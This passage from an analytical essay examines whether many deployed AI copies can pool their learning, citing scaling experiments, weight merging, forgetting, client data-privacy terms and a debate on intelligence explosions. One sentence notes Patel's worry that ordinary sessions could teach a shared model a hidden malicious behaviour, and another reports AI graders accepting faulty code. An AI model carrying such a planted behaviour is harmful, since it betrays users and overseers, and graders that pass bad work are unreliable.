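where N is the number of judges. Each doubling of the judges raised the number of issues by about 61%. The first judge found about eight, and the thirty-second added about two. The exponent ranged from 0.62 to 0.76, depending on how similar two notes had to be to count as one issue.

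Each judge had a different personality and level of expertise, but this variety doesn't seem necessary for agents to keep finding new faults, because 32 identical agents without assigned personalities produced nearly the same exponent, 0.67. Small random differences at the start of a conversation can evidently lead copies with the same weights to quite different problems.

This result also fits Hutter's account of rare problems, in which the number of different problems met after n trials grows roughly as n^(1/α) and the learning exponent is 1 − 1/α. If 1/α is 0.69, the learning exponent is 0.31, almost exactly the figure used for the million copies. The range of 0.62 to 0.76 gives learning exponents of 0.24 to 0.38. The match could be a coincidence, because the data cover only five doublings and the researchers did not check that every reported issue was a real fault. Someone would also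 have to fix the faults before the chatbot improved.

Anthropic got a mixed result when it had agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, at a roughly constant rate. Agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. However, about half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per unit of computation. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so where the agents searched seems to have affected the results more than communication between them did.

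Copies can overlap heavily when they have less to set them apart. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those working on similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate. Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different backgrounds, but still much less than among people in the same situation.

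### Varying the number of contributing copies

None of these experiments plots performance against the number of copies that contributed experience while holding the model fixed. ShareMem's main tests compare one user's notes with everyone's, and SkillClaw had eight users throughout. The studies of teams and judges vary the number of agents, but all the agents work on the same question, project or chatbot.

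A direct experiment could give 1,000 copies of one model 50 tasks each, with every copy working for a different user. Researchers would build shared collections from the records of 1, 10, 100 and all 1,000 copies, give each collection to fresh copies, and test them on new tasks. If errors fell in a straight line against the number of copies pooled, with both on logarithmic axes, the slope would give the learning exponent for pooling. If the line flattened, that would suggest overlap among the records, a floor on errors or a limit on what the collections can convey.

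Two additions would help separate those explanations. First, a single copy could do 5,000 tasks for one user, the same total as the 100 copies, to show whether variety matters apart from the amount of experience. Second, the researchers could train the model's weights on the same records. If errors kept falling with training but not with notes, the notes would be what limits improvement.

The steeper the learning curve, the fewer test tasks are needed to detect it. If copies with the smallest collection fail half of the time and ten times as many contributors would halve that rate, about 30 independent test tasks per collection would be enough to detect the change at two standard errors. With the exponent of 0.025 implied by ShareMem's web test, the same increase in contributors would lower the failure rate only to about 47%, and detecting the change would take about 2,500 tasks per collection.

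## Which limits exact copying removes and which it leaves

Without such an experiment, the case for a large gain from pooling rests mainly on how software differs from people. Patel described the differences in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. If Google had an AI model as good as its best engineer, it could run a million copies, each with the engineer's judgment and tacit knowledge (knowledge that people use but cannot put into words). A firm has to train every person it hires, but it would train the AI only once, so it could give the AI much more training than any employee gets. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together.

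Patel borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. Even Intel's Copy Exactly! method reproduced only a manufacturing process, and each new factory still needed its own staff. In Patel's automated firm, a central AI sends out specialized copies and then absorbs what they have learned, without losing any tacit knowledge. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

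Exact copying does remove three limits on organizational learning. A company does not lose a model's weights the way Lockheed lost workers, copies have no reason to hesitate before asking one another for help, and copying a model also copies skills that nobody can describe.

### Combining what different copies learn

Pooling also requires combining what different copies have learned, and exact copying does not do this. Suppose one copy has learned tax law through changes to its weights, and another has learned contract law the same way. Copying the first one's weights onto the second erases what the second learned about contract law.

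The simplest way to combine them is to average:

merged weights = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Here w is the weights that all N copies started with, and Δ₁ is the change the first copy made to them. If only one of a thousand copies has learned a lesson, the average keeps a thousandth of that copy's change. Adding up the changes without dividing by N would keep the rare lesson at full strength, but a lesson that every copy had learned would then change the weights a thousand times too much. A developer could give some changes more influence, but would first have to work out which ones were worth keeping.

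In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) concedes that merging different users' versions of a model may be harder than updating each version separately, but he expects researchers to solve the problem in time.

### Notes, records and the saxophone

The same essay returns to the saxophone example from Patel's 2025 forecast. Patel argues that even an endless line of beginners, each leaving notes for the next, could never write a text that let a newcomer play well on the first try, because the experience eventually has to get into a brain. He thinks the same is true of many skills AI will need at work.

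The example is convincing for skills that take practice, but less so for facts and procedures. A capable model reading another copy's notes is often more like an experienced saxophonist learning a new piece than like a beginner. In the SkillClaw test, written instructions helped far more with saving a report than with working out deadlines. Zvi thinks memory, small sets of added weights and occasional retraining could teach a model the kind of preferences Patel wanted his tools to learn, though they would not enable radical changes.

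Another reply is that a developer can train the next model on the notes and full records of the sessions, so the experience does get into the weights. Similarly, human knowledge has grown over thousands of years because each generation teaches the next. On this view, developers that frequently retrain on records from deployed copies are already pooling experience, as Cursor did with its five-hour cycle.

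For this to work, the records have to contain some sign of what succeeded. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate all of its own past actions, good and bad alike. In the notation used for Cursor's training rule, the average direction of the update is

Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

When a model trains only on records of its own actions, its weights stay the same on average, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one and training can't raise them all together. With a limited number of records, the weights drift at random, which could make a chance mistake more likely in the future. To improve, the model needs information that wasn't already in its weights, such as a test result or a customer's correction.

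### Slow, noisy and misleading feedback

More copies can make up for noisy feedback. Suppose a new way of answering customers raises the share of cases an AI resolves from 50% to 51%. Detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 20,000 cases with each method. One copy handling 20 cases a day would need more than five years, while a thousand copies would need two days.

But more copies don't make slow feedback arrive sooner. If it takes three months to find out whether a sales strategy worked, a company can try only four in a row each year, each building on the last. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 rounds a year. The company could test a thousand strategies at once every quarter, but the short runs on EdgeBench showed that parallel attempts do not fully replace sequential ones.

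Misleading feedback is also hard to fix with more copies. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. Collecting more of these grades would measure the graders' opinion more precisely without bringing it closer to the maintainers'.

In a 2025 reply to Patel, Greenblatt identified a similar weakness. AI systems were worse than people at judging their own work in a way that would stay reliable if they trained on those judgments, and they learned less from each example. Greenblatt thought both were differences of degree and that AI was improving at both.

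### Local and outdated knowledge

Exact copying doesn't help when a lesson is true at only one client, and it can do harm. In the ShareMem experiments, for example, some agents applied another user's preferences.

Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, uses a thought experiment in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) to show how much the number of people in a job matters. If 1,000 people in the same occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, an AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience. If only one person held the role, the AI would have to shadow that person and would get only four months of experience in the same period.

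Storing local knowledge in separate weights can also waste computing capacity. The chips that run a large model work efficiently only when they produce many responses at once using the same weights. Patel roughly estimates that DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 at a time. A large company could use its own version that heavily, but a single user with a personal version might need over a hundred times as much computing capacity per response. The problem would largely disappear if local knowledge fitted into a small set of additional weights.

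Other knowledge is useful everywhere until it goes out of date. Suppose again that 4% of what a model has learned from its users becomes obsolete each month. If the developer retrains it every six months, about 22% is out of date just before each update. Weekly retraining would reduce that to about 1%, but only if the new records already reflected the changes. Just after a new tax law takes effect, even a million records may all come from cases under the old law.

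There seems to be little direct evidence about how fast deployed models' knowledge becomes obsolete. Forethought describes a related problem in AI research that it calls a paradigm tax. Current models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist at first, and a few AI-written papers would not make up for it. AI might therefore be worse at using its own inventions than at using methods it learned from people. Forethought expects developers to overcome this by generating more varied examples or finding ways to learn from fewer, though this would take some time.

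### How new training damages old abilities

Training can also make a model worse at things it could already do, because different abilities share the same weights. A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the old task has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 2. The weights (2, 0) produce that answer. A new task has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 4. Training on the new task alone raises both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (3, 1). The new answer is now correct, but the old one has changed from 2 to 3. The weights (2, 2) would have solved both tasks, and training on a mixture of old and new examples would find them.

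Overlapping abilities are much harder to identify in a model with billions of weights. Mixing in old examples protects only the abilities those examples exercise, and testing before release finds only the damage the tests cover. This risk is one reason most leading developers have not adopted continuous updates.

Exact copying makes the damage easier to undo because the developer can keep the old weights and go back to them, though this would also discard whatever the newer version had learned since. Patel also worries that someone could deliberately use ordinary sessions to teach a shared model a hidden malicious behavior.

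### Clients who forbid training on their data

Many businesses have not agreed to let AI developers train on their sessions at all. Three major providers have similar rules for business customers:

- Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in late November 2026, the company may not train models on what customers submit or on the responses they receive. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for customers who choose to join its Development Partner Program.
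- OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes an opt-in for those who want to help improve its models.
- A Google Cloud customer posting as msamo, in *Clarification on Training Restriction Clause in GCP Terms*, quotes a clause that forbids Google to train on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction.

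Some clients have refused to share their data. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) cites a report that a large American financial firm, a utility and a software company each turned down requests for data. Companies may object even to storage. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an adviser to businesses who recalled an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that Anthropic says it keeps the data to check for misuse, but that some companies now limit which models their employees can use and for what.

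Exact copying makes these fears more reasonable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can codify local knowledge that was previously tacit and inseparable from the people who held it. A bank that loses one experienced loan officer to a competitor loses only what that person knew, but if a shared model had learned from all of the bank's loan officers, every competitor could use their knowledge the next day.

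But a contract is easier to change than a slow experiment. Patel expects developers to subsidize clients who allow training and perhaps deny their best models to those who refuse. Forethought argues that a developer could pay a client more than all the client's expected future profits, because a model trained on the client's data would create more value across the economy than the client could alone. The client could also have a model trained for its exclusive use, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already provide for. That would protect the client's advantage, but other clients would learn nothing from its data.

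### How large and how fast a jump to expect

People who accept that these limits exist still disagree about how much they matter.

| Position | Size of the jump | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel's 2025 forecast | One model learns every job and may become superintelligent | Rapid once AI can learn on the job well |
| Forethought | AI learns to do most work in competitive industries | Within about a year of an explosive phase of AI research |
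| Reed | Gains come field by field, with no general jump from automated AI research | As fast as deployment supplies real problems |
| Retraining already pools experience | Little or no separate jump when continual learning arrives | Gradual, depending on how often developers retrain and how good the feedback is |

In Forethought's scenario, broad on-the-job learning comes last. AI first matches people at AI research, then rapidly improves its own software inside data centers, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. It then learns thousands of other jobs from data about them. Shortages of data would slow the explosion, partly because AI can't keep improving by imitating experts once it is better than they are. But progress could still accelerate. If successive steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Forethought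 would be surprised if the shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion.

Reed doubts that research inside a data center could produce general ability, because AI gets good at what it can practice, and most jobs have plenty of commentary but no record of the steps people took. Reed cites the job of choosing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Learning more from each example does not help when there are none. Reed also doubts that simulation could supply the missing examples, because customers often reveal what they want only when they have a real choice to make. On this view, AI becomes capable through slow and expensive deployment.

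Forethought answers that AI would need to learn only a better method of learning inside the data center, not the jobs themselves. A neural network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Reed replies that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. Forethought has the better argument, because developers could invent a method using some digital tasks and test it on very different ones.

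AIs would still have to wait for results to find a better method, though. An AI might learn from four months of recordings to run a sales department as people do now, but finding out whether a new strategy works better could take several more months each time. Forethought and Reed both expect AI to need real-world data for most jobs. They disagree mainly about how long it would take to collect that data and learn from it.

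If retraining already pools experience, faster updates alone should bring little improvement. Suppose a developer has two years of records from steady use and switches from monthly to daily retraining. Its model gains at most about one more month of experience, an increase of 4%. With a learning exponent of 0.3, that cuts errors by about 1%. A sudden jump in performance would require learning much more from each session, or access to sessions that developers could not previously use.
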